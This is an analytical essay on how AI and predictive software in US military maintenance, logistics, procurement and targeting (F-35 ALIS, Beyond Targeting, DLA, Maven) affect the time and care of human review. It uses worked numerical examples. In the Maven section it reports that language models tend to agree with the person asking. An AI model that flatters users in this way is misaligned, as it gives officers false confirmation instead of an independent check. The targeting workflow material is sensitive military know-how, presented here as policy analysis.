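The F-35 fighter's Prognostic Health Management system diagnoses faults and predicts a few of them. After a flight, maintainers download its data, and the aircraft's logistics software, ALIS, automatically writes work orders. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E (2024), assessed the system using data from December 2018 to September 2019. The public can read a redacted version of the assessment because a watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight, obtained it through a freedom of information request (*F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*).

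The aircraft was required to go at least 50 hours between false alarms, but all three variants went less than one hour. Supervisors signed off about 95 per cent of the false alarms without anyone troubleshooting the aircraft. Mechanics spent an average of one hour on each of the rest before concluding that nothing was wrong. Maintainers at a Florida air base told Congressman Michael Turner's delegation that ALIS had an 80 per cent false-positive rate (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bring Us This ALIS, They Said*).

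The US fleet flew more than 46,000 hours in the test period. At one false alarm an hour, a low estimate, it would have had about 46,000 false alarms, compared with 920 at the required rate. Mechanics would have spent about 2,300 hours troubleshooting 2,300 of these alarms, and supervisors would have signed off the other 43,700. At an assumed five minutes each, the sign-offs would have added about 3,600 hours. DOT&E also found that most of the burden fell on the people who manage maintenance and keep the records, rather than the mechanics.

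Engineers added filters to ALIS to remove known false alarms before they became work orders. But new aircraft software and hardware tended to produce new false alarms, and the filters lagged behind. Warnings about flight safety were far more reliable, with only three false ones in flight during the whole period.

The system also missed real faults. It detected an estimated 87 per cent of the F-35A faults it should have found, so people had to find about one in eight themselves. Of the confirmed misses, 74 per cent were critical failures, which make an aircraft unsafe to fly or unable to complete one of its missions.

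The F-35B and F-35C scored 98 per cent, but DOT&E warned that this might be optimistic. A missed fault counts against the software only if a person reports it, and pilots of those variants reported far fewer. If the software detects 87 of 100 faults, it scores 87 per cent when people report all 13 it missed, but 98 per cent (87 out of 89) when they report only two.

These data are old, and the Pentagon is replacing ALIS with a system called ODIN. In February 2024, DOT&E said that faster ODIN hardware had reached some units but was still running ALIS software, with many of the same problems. A later DOT&E entry, *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, listed the first ODIN software release for the summer of 2025 and two more for 2026. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, said in November 2024 that almost 90 per cent of the aircraft's components were performing better than required (The Spokesman-Review).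 That responds to complaints about parts breaking, but it doesn't address alarms about parts that haven't failed.

### Why people stop looking

A supervisor who dismisses a false alarm saves time and suffers no consequences. After hundreds of false alarms, she has good reason to dismiss the next one that looks the same. This is called alarm fatigue, and it can develop even in a careful person because her experience keeps confirming that she was right to dismiss them.

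Suppose, again with invented figures, that she receives 1,000 warnings, of which 20 are true. She dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones and two true ones that resemble them. Of her 933 dismissals, 931, or 99.8 per cent, are correct. Yet a tenth of the real faults are still on the aircraft. She may never learn of her two mistakes unless one of the parts fails and someone looks up the old work order.

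DOT&E's 95 per cent covers only false alarms, so it doesn't measure how often F-35 supervisors dismissed true ones. Supervisors may have dismissed many of the alarms because they knew well how the system behaved. But maintainers also distrusted other information in ALIS, which is partly why all three test squadrons tracked key details of their aircraft and equipment by hand.

Maintainers on the destroyer USS Mason lost trust in predictive maintenance software and then partly regained it. In the Navy's first trial, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some algorithms were wrong. For a second trial, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. GAO gives no figures, and the Navy made both changes at once, so it is unclear which mattered more. The crew's doubts were reasonable while the algorithms were faulty, and coaching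 without the corrections would have taught them to trust bad advice.

Accurate systems create the opposite problem, automation bias. One airline told GAO that more than 95 per cent of its predictive prompts were valid. Its mechanics have little reason to ignore a prompt, so they may be slower to suspect a bad one.

In the findings described here, GAO, DOT&E and the Inspector General attribute no accident to a maintainer who judged a warning too quickly. For now, harm from hurried review in this field is an inference from the number of warnings and how people respond to them.

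### More days, but not more hours

A forecast can give maintainers time that a breakdown would not. With a week's notice, they can inspect the part, ask an engineer and order a replacement if the supply system has one. This leaves more room for human review, although the Apache crew would have had only hours.

Advance notice doesn't create more working hours, however. If a squadron fits sensors to more parts and receives ten times as many warnings, it has a tenth of the time for each. A week's notice lets the squadron move work from a busy day to a quiet one, but that doesn't help if every day brings too many warnings. The Navy now takes some sensor readings once a second instead of once an hour. The extra data could lead to better forecasts or just more of them, depending partly on where engineers set the threshold.

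Forecasts can also save labour, which units could then use to judge warnings. In 2018 an Army transport company in Hawaii saved 6,100 maintenance hours by adjusting the schedule for tasks such as oil changes. But military policies tie the number of maintainers to hours of work, so a unit that saves hours may eventually lose people. GAO reports that temporary exemptions let units use the saved hours to work on maintenance backlogs for other equipment. If those exemptions lapse, a successful forecasting programme could leave units with fewer people to check its warnings.

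### When "ready" reaches the planners

Maintenance data also feed the readiness figures that commanders use. An aircraft counts as mission capable if it can fly at least one of its types of mission, and as fully mission capable if it can fly all of them. The Pentagon's Inspector General found that F-35s were available to fly only half the time in fiscal 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Watchdog Blames Lockheed for Poor F-35 Maintenance* (2025). In June 2026, GAO reported that only about one in four was fully mission capable at any given time in fiscal 2025 (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*). It blamed software shortcomings, corrosion and a lack of spare parts, and better warnings could help with only some of these problems.

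Even these percentages come from imperfect records. The Congressional Budget Office once left the F-35 out of a study of aircraft availability because the Air Force's tracking system did not accurately record the F-35A's availability or flying hours, according to POGO's *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021*.

Such data are starting to move directly to the people who plan operations. In 2020 the Army ran an experiment that sent data from ground vehicles to command networks. Officials said this would let the vehicles' maintenance alerts feed into logistics and resource planning. A maintainer who reads an alert may know that the sensor is unreliable, but a planner several steps away is more likely to see only whether the vehicle counts as ready.

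Suppose a planner's screen shows ten aircraft as ready, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of dropping out before take-off. A plan that needs all ten will have them only 60 per cent of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times), while a plan that needs nine will have enough 91 per cent of the time, though the screen shows the same ten aircraft for both plans. If one bad software update can ground several aircraft together, the risk of losing half the formation is also much higher than it would be if the aircraft failed independently.

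In 13 of 20 F-35 trials that combined attacks on air defences with strikes on ground targets, too few aircraft were fit to fly on the day to make up the planned formations of four of the same variant. DOT&E let the testers fly with three aircraft or mix the variants.

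## Supply and air planning: what happens when the delays are removed

Planners need to know which aircraft are fit to fly, how many shells each battery has left, which roads are safe and which pilots are qualified on which weapon. Individual units keep much of this information in spreadsheets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) proposes two decision-support systems that would gather it and draft plans from it. One would keep the US Army's artillery supplied with ammunition, and the other would speed up the planning of air attacks.

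Both systems are proposals by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who say that neither exists yet, although the military may be developing some of the parts. Their forecasts draw on how delivery companies operate and on the Army's use of the Maven Smart System for artillery targeting, where they say 20 people did work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

### Four steps to an ammunition delivery

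Supplying an artillery unit with ammunition takes four steps. Staff first forecast how much the unit will need, based on the planned targets, the pace of operations and the enemy's situation. The unit then reports what it holds, what it has fired and what it expects to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. Next, logistics staff check these reports, find out what the depots have and write an order. Finally, they decide who will carry the ammunition and by which route, and clear the trip with the commanders whose areas the lorries will cross.

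The second step is the weakest. The stock reports, known as LOGSTATs, have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staff exchange much of the other information by voice, email and chat.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would extend the Maven Smart System, which already holds the planned targets, to all four steps. If units, depots and transport companies entered their stocks digitally, the software could update a draft order after every fire mission or change of plan. The order would remain a draft until a commander reviewed and sent it. With a live map of routes and threats, the software could also produce a delivery plan in minutes.

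Such a system could catch some errors that people miss. Suppose a tired clerk reports 200 rockets when the battery has 20. If the software has records showing that the battery started the day with 120 and has fired 100, it can flag the figure at once. Today the mistake might go unnoticed until the launchers are empty. But the check needs two independent sources. If the morning's figure came from an earlier report by the same clerk, both figures could be wrong.

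The officer's job would also change. Compiling an order by telephone teaches an officer which batteries exaggerate their needs and which depot's figures are always a day old. If the draft arrives finished, the officer has more time to question it but may not know what to ask. The consequences of a bad order are usually limited and soon visible. A battery runs short, or drivers make a dangerous trip for nothing.

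### How scarce ammunition protects review time

The case for faster resupply is that Maven has made artillery targeting so quick that the guns could soon run out of ammunition. It is an inference, and not a finding of *Beyond Targeting*, that this shortage also protects the time for human review. A force can attack only as many targets as its ammunition allows:

most targets attacked per day = rounds delivered per day ÷ rounds per target

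Suppose software nominates 300 targets a day, each target needs two rockets, and lorries deliver 200 rockets a day. The force can attack 100 targets a day, and ten reviewers working ten hours each can spend an hour on each one. If better planning raises deliveries to 600 rockets a day, the force can attack all 300 targets, but the reviewers have only 20 minutes for each. To keep the full hour, the commander would have to cap attacks at 100 a day, making review the bottleneck even though there were enough rockets for 300 attacks.

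Scarcity also forces commanders to choose among targets. If 2 per cent of the 100 best-supported targets are mistakes, and 8 per cent of the other 200, then attacking only the first 100 means 2 mistaken attacks, while attacking all 300 means 18. Attacks triple and mistakes rise ninefold, even if every review is as good as before. The real effect is probably weaker, because commanders also rank targets by importance, and the evidence for an important target may be thin.

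A shortage of shells is still a poor safeguard, because it can leave soldiers without covering fire, and a unit that has run out of guided rockets may use less accurate shells on the same target. But it does limit the rate of fire, and that limit matters more as targeting gets faster. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

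### Seventy-two hours to plan a day of flying

The second proposal is far larger and concerns the joint air tasking cycle, in which staff at an air operations centre plan each day's attacks over the preceding three days. They match hundreds of targets with weapons, aircraft, crews, escorts, tankers and radio frequencies. The timetable dates from the Vietnam War, and US manuals from 2018 and 2024 still use it.

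| Stage | Hours before flying starts | Result | What software would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | The commander's priorities | Nothing in this proposal |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | A ranked target list, then locked | Keep one current record for all headquarters |
| Weapons and allocation | 48 to 18 | A master attack plan | Gather data for choosing weapons, and draft the allocation |
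| Orders | 18 to 12 | The air tasking order, which schedules every flight | Write the documents |

The day of flying follows, and staff assess the results during and after it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco count 60 hours of steps that software would speed up. Two of the stages overlap by 12 hours, so these steps take 48 hours of elapsed time. Even if they took no time, the cycle would last 24 hours.

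Allocation is the step best suited to automation. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten groups of aircraft to ten targets, even before considering tankers or timing. Scheduling algorithms can find good plans without trying every combination, and companies such as FedEx, UPS and Amazon use them daily. Drawing on a 2005 dissertation by three Air Force officers, the authors estimate that allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours. They think it might take only a few hours with software, including review. They don't expect software to choose weapons reliably or plan the details of individual missions, and would leave those tasks to experienced people.

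Scheduling air missions is similar to scheduling parcel deliveries. A delivery algorithm does not check whether an address is correct, and an air planning system likewise would not check the target list, so it could send a suitable aircraft and bomb to the wrong building. A parcel company can collect a misdelivered parcel, but a strike cannot be undone.

The main obstacle is access to data. In one of the paper's examples, a target needs four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two available pilots and two F-35s that can each carry two of the missiles. The squadron's own files may be the only record of whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile, so a planner has to call and ask. A shared database would make the call unnecessary, but it would also remove a conversation in which someone might mention that one of the jets developed a fault an hour ago. Units that guard their data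 worry that outsiders will misread it or miss its limitations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these concerns reasonable, and want the units to help design the system instead of keeping the data to themselves.

### An out-of-date no-strike list

Some delays come from work that nobody would want to keep. Planners have recently built the target list mostly in Excel and PowerPoint. Security rules and poor connections often force headquarters to edit separate copies, which staff then have to reconcile.

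Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that out-of-date copies can lead to civilian harm or attacks on friendly troops. Suppose new intelligence shows that a warehouse on the target list is now a clinic. One headquarters removes it and adds it to the no-strike list, the register of places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack. Another headquarters still has yesterday's files and goes on planning the strike. A single record that updates for everyone would remove this kind of error without reducing the time for review, and it is the clearest safety benefit in either proposal.

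Faster sharing would not correct information that is wrong at the source. The paper cites NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as a mistake made under the older methods. US officials said afterwards that the databases used to check the target did not have the embassy's current address. Sharing those databases faster would have spread the same error to every headquarters. Separate copies have a small advantage here, because someone may ask why two of them differ.

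### What can happen while a plan waits

Planners lock the target list 36 hours before flying starts, and the flights are spread over the next 24 hours. The list is between 36 and 60 hours old when a bomb falls. In that time an analyst may get a better photograph, or a second headquarters may object. The slow steps leave time for people to find errors, although they were not designed for that purpose. A correct list can also go out of date during the delay.

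In an invented example that compares these two effects, planners lock a list of 300 targets, 12 of which are already mistakes. Every hour, there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will notice any given mistake and remove the target. Every hour, one in 1,000 of the sound targets also becomes a mistake, for instance because a family moves into an empty building.

| Unnoticed mistakes | After 36 hours | After 6 hours |
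|---|---|---|
| Already on the list when it was locked | 5.8 | 10.6 |
| Arose during the wait | 7.2 | 1.6 |
| Total | 13.0 | 12.2 |

With these figures, the six-hour wait is slightly safer. If places change half as fast, the 36-hour wait is safer, leaving about 9.4 mistakes compared with 11.4 for the six-hour wait. A shorter cycle is therefore more likely to protect civilians in a city that people are fleeing than in a district where little changes from week to week.

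A force could shorten the wait and search harder for mistakes. To catch as many of the original 12 in 6 hours as in 36, reviewers would need about an 11 per cent chance of noticing each one every hour, nearly six times the old rate. That would take more people or much better tools.

The locked list has long annoyed commanders. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors saw General Tommy Franks repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen existing targets that had become urgent. A separate process handles unexpected targets, but it relies on a few aircraft held on alert. Adding a target to the main plan means taking aircraft from another mission, which then needs replacements, new tanker times and new frequencies. Software could work through these changes and offer planners a few options.

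Such a late switch may skip little review if analysts examined the target weeks ago, although someone should check that the place has not changed. A target that is new to everyone is more worrying, because if planners can add it ten hours before take-off instead of 36, anyone who might object has 26 fewer hours to do so.

### Faster response or longer review

Discussing ammunition, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the time saved could be used to respond more quickly, or to review plans and explore alternatives for longer than staff can now. They say the choice depends on "operational circumstances".

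The same choice arises in air planning. If allocation took 3 hours instead of 15, a force could keep the 72-hour cycle and use the 12 hours saved for review. Ten reviewers working through those hours would have 24 extra minutes for each of 300 targets. The force could instead shorten the cycle to 60 hours, which would give the reviewers no extra time.

It could also use the benefit to reduce staff. The paper forecasts that automation will let planners concentrate on oversight and review, and that fewer planners will be needed. Both can happen to some extent, but an officer who moves to another post is no longer available for review. If five of those ten reviewers left, the extra time per target would fall from 24 minutes to 12.

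The paper lists pressure to cut time and people further among the main risks. Leaders who watch software move information quickly may underestimate the time and people that judgment still requires, since software doesn't speed up every step equally. A force that has cut its staff may also cope badly when the software fails, because the people who knew how to build the plan by hand might have left.

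Another risk is that people will check less. Officers have learned to verify what they are told. A shared system makes this easier because the supporting reports are in one place, but staff under pressure may assume the software has already compared the reports and stop checking them.

The paper names two further human risks, automation bias and the habit of leaving thinking to a tool. For the second, it cites research linking heavy reliance on AI tools to lower critical-thinking scores. This correlation can't show which came first, because people who find critical thinking hard may use the tools more.

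The technical risks include known weaknesses of image recognition, such as poor results in unfamiliar terrain and misleading confidence scores. A model trained on sharp images may also fail when only blurred ones are available. The military generally lacks tools that warn operators when an output is likely to be wrong.

To limit these risks, the authors would give language models only narrow tasks, such as preparing versions of documents that allies may read. They also want well-designed screens, certified operators and continuous testing. These safeguards help a reviewer who has time to use them. The authors conclude that the effect on civilian harm will depend largely on how well leaders manage the software's introduction and oversight. But they measure benefit mostly in hours and staff saved, which would not show whether leaders had managed these well.

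### Nineteen thousand flagged suppliers

Earlier in the supply chain, the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys parts, fuel and other goods for US forces, already uses AI models to identify suppliers that might sell it counterfeit, substandard or overpriced items. Agency staff say that one tool examines a supplier's behaviour and past performance as well as patterns of fraud. Five months after the system's introduction, an official told Federal News Network that it assesses risk by supplier, item and price.

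Defense One's *DLA turns to analytics to fight fraudulent contractors* (2017) describes swindlers who registered new supplier codes in the names of real companies but with their own bank details, then won contracts and delivered bad parts or none.

By May 2025 the models had analysed 43,000 vendors and marked more than 19,000 as potentially high risk, according to *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Illuminate Supply Chain Risk* (Roberts, 2025), by the agency's chief information officer. That is 44 per cent of all the vendors, so a buyer can't learn very much from a flag. Even if the flagged group included every bad supplier, bad suppliers would be only about 2.3 times as common in it as among all vendors (43,000 ÷ 19,000). If 2 per cent of all vendors were bad, at most about 4.5 per cent of the flagged ones would be. However, the label covers more than suspected fraud, and a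 company close to bankruptcy may deserve it too.

People check these flags before they award a contract. The agency's purchasing rule, *Business Decision Analytics (BDA) dashboard*, allows contracting officers, product specialists and fraud lawyers to consult the results, which come with suggestions for reducing the risk. Use of the dashboard is optional. A contracting officer who uses it may not base a decision on its data alone and remains fully responsible for the purchase.

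This is a sound rule, but it protects an honest supplier only if the officer has time to find other evidence. Checking 19,000 suppliers once, at two hours each, would take 38,000 hours, or a year's work for about 21 people. An officer without that time can ignore the flag, as F-35 supervisors did with most false alarms, or quietly choose another company. Roberts notes that more than 90 per cent of the strategic materials the Pentagon was short of in fiscal 2023 had one domestic supplier or none, so sometimes there is no other company to choose.

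His one example of success is a case in which information from the models triggered an investigation. The suspect pleaded guilty to supplying parts made in Turkey for US weapon systems after falsely certifying that the company had complied with procurement law. Reece (2025), in *DLA applying AI to supply chain risk management, warfighter readiness*, also reports that the analyses have helped to prosecute vendors. Because prosecutions are slow and require strong proof, counting them understates how many flags were right, and the count can't be used to estimate how many were wrong.

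The agency has since automated more of its work. Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reported that nearly 200 "agentic" bots, programs that carry out tasks with little step-by-step direction, were already running autonomously there in September 2026. How much review a bot needs depends on its task, and one that copies invoice numbers needs less than one that chooses a supplier.

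### Maven and the munitions stocks

Maven is spreading into logistics. US Transportation Command, which moves troops and equipment around the world, began using it in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Makes Its Way Into U.S. Transportation Command* (2025). In September 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, listed logistics, supply chains, readiness and budgets among its further uses and said the aim was to make "better decisions faster". He added that the war with Iran had shown the need for a better view of munitions stocks (ExecutiveGov, 2026).

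Stanley said Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Later that month, a Pentagon official said more than 100,000 people were using it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), compared with 30,000 active users in March. In October, the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

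This is a step towards the shared data that *Beyond Targeting* calls for, but it only lets staff see munitions stocks and does not order ammunition automatically. The data are not ready either. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency, which handles roughly 13 billion transactions, was still working in October to give its staff one authoritative source in place of several systems.

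A better view of stocks could even slow the rate of fire. A commander who can see that guided rockets will run out in ten days may save them for the most important targets, which would leave reviewers with fewer cases to examine. Planning software can get existing rockets to the launchers sooner, but it can't make new ones. A depot of 6,000 rockets lasts 30 days at 200 a day and ten days at 600. Once they run out, the rate of fire again depends on how quickly factories can make more.

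## The Maven Smart System and the first selection of targets

Palantir built the Maven Smart System for targeting, well before anyone used it to look at munitions stocks. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice, helped develop it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

Maven had 20,000 active users in May 2025, more than four times as many as in March 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. CSIS reports that the budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network.

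### From a yellow box to a fire order

CSIS describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, in which a yellow box appears around an object in live satellite or drone imagery. A user selects the object, compares the aircraft or guns that could hit it, orders the strike and watches the result. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes more steps in the Corps's exercises, where soldiers also narrow the list to lawful targets, rank them and send a request up the chain of command. The table combines the two accounts.

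| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks and labels an object in imagery | An analyst confirms or rejects the label |
| Nomination | Puts the available data about the object on one map | Staff choose it as a target, check that it is lawful and rank it |
| Pairing | Ranks weapons by factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel | A user picks one |
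| Approval | Carries the request to the commander | The commander approves or refuses |
| Fire order | Sends the target data and the order to the artillery's own control system | The unit fires |
| Assessment | Displays and stores imagery of the damage | Analysts judge the effect |

A person acts at every step, but at several steps that person now accepts or rejects something the software has prepared. Katrina Manson says in an interview, Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that the developers' own decision loop had six points where people were present. Computers were taking over at three of them, and a person was becoming a supervisor at one. Her count is based on reporting from 2023 and 2024. She doesn't list the six points, so they may not match the rows of the table.

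The clearest gain comes from connecting the steps directly. Stanley, the Pentagon's digital and AI chief, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. A wrong digit in a retyped grid reference can shift the point of impact by a kilometre, and a direct connection removes that danger. It also removes people who might have noticed a mistake, as with the phone calls in air planning.

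### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about the system is that 20 people used it to do work that had once taken 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date this to 2022 and compare it with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their source is Probasco's earlier study, which makes a narrower claim. She writes that the Corps, with roughly 20 people in its own cell, matched the performance of the 2003 time-critical targeting cell, which handled urgent targets and "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

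The 20 are only the members of a cell, while the 2,000 appear to include everyone whose work supported one. The Corps's cell had plenty of support too. At least 21 companies worked on the software, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. Company engineers sat beside soldiers during exercises, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them. Many of these people also served other units, so it would be wrong to add them all to the 20, but a fair comparison would include some of them or leave out much of the 2,000.

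Probasco doesn't define "performance". She gives no number of targets, time per target or error rate for either cell, and no source for the 2003 figures. Her subject was how the Army and its contractors built the system, and she considered the details of its use unsuitable for publication. The Corps gave her team data from the system, interviews and access to training, so the researchers may have had good grounds for the comparison, but outsiders can't check it.

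Scarlet Dragon is an exercise that starts with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. In a speech reported by MeriTalk (2024), General John Cogbill of the Corps said that it began as a way to find targets with AI and pass them digitally to a shooter, "thereby shortening a kill chain". An exercise of this kind can show how fast a request travels from an analyst to a gun, but it can show whether anyone would notice that a target was a clinic only if the organisers include one.

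In May 2025 Whitworth, then head of NGA, made a stronger claim, that the 20 people could "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell. CSIS dates the result to the exercises of 2023 and 2024, not 2022.

If the comparison is roughly right, the effect of the smaller staff on human review depends on what the other 1,980 people had been doing. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in 2026 that before such software people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. He wasn't describing the 2003 cell in particular, and the figures are surely rough. But if they applied to that cell, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts. Even if software took over all the collecting and 20 people spent their whole day on analysis, the same number of targets would get only a third of the attention they used to get. A cell of 60 would have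 kept the old level of attention with 97 per cent fewer staff.

### A thousand targets a day, then five thousand

According to Manson's account, as summarised in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the system takes in more than 179 data feeds. That count came from Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, in 2024 and has since risen. Manson also reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 a day afterwards. CSIS traces the figure for this fivefold gain to one unnamed NGA official in Manson's book, who said that it came on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

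Even with many feeds, only a few may cover a given building, and those few may not be independent of each other.

The language models speed up the steps around a decision but do not find the targets, as Manson explains in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told her that they can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time, and help analysts work out what an enemy intends. An analyst doing this reading and comparing herself might notice that something doesn't fit, though the models may detect some things that she would miss. But Manson warns that the models also tend to give answers that agree with the person asking, so an officer who asks one to confirm a suspicion does not get an independent second opinion.

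"Processed" is a vague word, since it presumably also covers targets that staff examine and then reject or save for later. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, goes further and says the language models let the United States identify and hit 5,000 targets a day. The published strike counts from the war with Iran are far lower. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 7,800 in roughly the first four weeks, or fewer than 300 a day on average. According to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, Stanley declared under oath that the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, which is about 500 targets a day.

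The multiples, including the tenfold gain, make more sense as estimates of how fast staff can prepare targets than of how many strikes a force can carry out. According to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*, the first day's total was nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" attack on Iraq, so a force without Maven had managed more than half as much two decades earlier.

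The number of targets struck limits how many people a force can harm by mistake, but the time reviewers have for each target depends on the number processed, because rejecting a target properly can take as long as approving it. Nobody has published how many people review the 5,000 targets, so the time available for each can't be calculated.

Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 made them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds per target, and a single commander who approved everything would have 3.6 seconds per decision. Many of these decisions could be easy, such as dismissing a row of parked buses, and several units might share them. The figure is also a goal, not a result, although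 Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* presents 1,000 recommendations an hour as something the system can already do.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

Soldiers did not trust the software at first. In Somalia, the earliest models processed each video frame separately, so their markings flickered on and off, and analysts soon stopped using the models. Opinion there began to shift when a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. One soldier in the XVIII Airborne Corps told Bloomberg that the technology didn't work.

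Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who also came to trust the system after doubting it. According to GZERO Media, he then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared on his screen, though he could see little about why the system had flagged them.

This account describes one man's experience, as told to a journalist, and doesn't include how many times he clicked or how often he was wrong. He may have been confirming labels early in the process, before other people checked the target and anyone fired. If so, the danger is that a later reviewer sees "confirmed by an analyst" and assumes that the analyst had a reason. It was also sensible for him to accept nearly all the suggestions if they were almost always right.

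Maven's accuracy is hard to establish. Bloomberg published the most specific comparison in early 2024. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Corps. If both figures measure the same thing, a targeter who accepts every Maven label gets through far more images than one who examines them himself, but makes more errors per image. The lower figures for unfamiliar terrain also come from this earlier period.

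Conditions explain part of the difference. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models had not been adapted to snow or tanks, Manson says. Engineers retrained them overnight, using images of the long column of tanks on the way to Kyiv. In 2021 and 2022 the military cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, according to *Point, click, destroy*. A single accuracy figure for Maven therefore covers many models, some much better than others.

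These results are old for a technology that developers update every few months, so the system may no longer score 60 per cent. CSIS writes that by all accounts its performance has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. The language models also change. In 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's Claude models within six months. Whatever the military learned from testing Claude may not apply to a replacement.

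### The commanders' answer

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that AI cuts processes that took hours or days to seconds, but that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, similarly told Task & Purpose that AI may support the kill chain but must not control it, and that commanders must keep appropriate judgment over the use of force.

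Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an Army officer who works with AI, writes in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) that between detection and attack, analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the target and a commander decides. Army doctrine makes the commander the final authority on the target and the acceptable risk. On this view, someone who accepts a detection is only passing it to other people whose job is to question it.

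The commanders can also point to the backlog that led to Project Maven, when much of what the sensors collected was never reviewed. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said his staff often left much of what they collected "on the floor" because they had too few analysts. The satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its imagery. Analysts also used to collect printouts from terminals in different places, but the Maven Smart System lets them see other sensors, friendly troops and civilian populations on the same map.

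Cukor's percentages support this argument too. If analysts spent only 3 per cent of their time on analysis, a force that automated the rest of their work and kept its staff could spend more than 30 times as long analysing each target, an increase few other reforms could match.

There is evidence that users sometimes overrule the system. Probasco found that operators deliberately switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Other soldiers saw a model get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. These people knew the limits of their tools and had the authority to act on what they saw, which is much of what meaningful intervention requires. They had also trained alongside the developers, an advantage that most of the system's 100,000 users probably lack.

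The system may also make it easier to hold people responsible. Manson has heard the argument that, because the software tags every piece of data, investigators can trace a decision back through its stages, which they can't do when it was made over the telephone.

Much of this is persuasive, and it shows that the software doesn't pick targets and fire by itself. But doctrine sets out what staff should do, and they may do less of it when the target list is long. A lawyer's check counts as legal review whether it takes two minutes or an hour. Fecteau himself worries less about the removal of people than about groupthink, in which reviewers confirm the model's logic instead of challenging it. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour because users can validate the AI's labels, but that doesn't establish how carefully they do so.

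Some of the system's supporters don't expect the present division of work to last. General Chris Donahue, who pioneered Maven's use in Ukraine and now commands US land forces in Europe, told Manson that all of this would eventually be automated. Bob Work, Project Maven's founder, described a system that finds targets and pairs them with weapons as "autonomy at rest", and thought AI had always been about pursuing autonomy.

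### Evidence that would settle it

Manson told Hendrix that outsiders could judge whether decisions get enough checking only if the military revealed how long it spends on each one and how many sources it uses to confirm each target. Much of this information should already exist if the software tags data as thoroughly as its supporters say.

Whitworth said in 2025 that in a recent exercise a targeting cell had cut the time from sensing to engagement from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense). Any review of a newly detected target had to happen within that time, so it took minutes at most. Unless the targets were about to move or fire, the cell could have used some of the saved time for review but engaged sooner instead.

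Review times alone wouldn't be enough, because a quick reviewer may be a good one. The share of nominations that reviewers reject seems a better guide, but it can mislead because it depends on both how many nominations are mistakes and how many of those mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose 200 of 1,000 nominations are mistakes one year, and reviewers reject 160 of them, so 40 get through. The next year, reviewers reject only 80 of 1,000. If the software improved and only 100 nominations were mistakes, reviewers still caught 80 per cent of them and 20 got through. If there were still 200 mistakes, reviewers, perhaps hurried, caught only 40 per cent of them and 120 got through.

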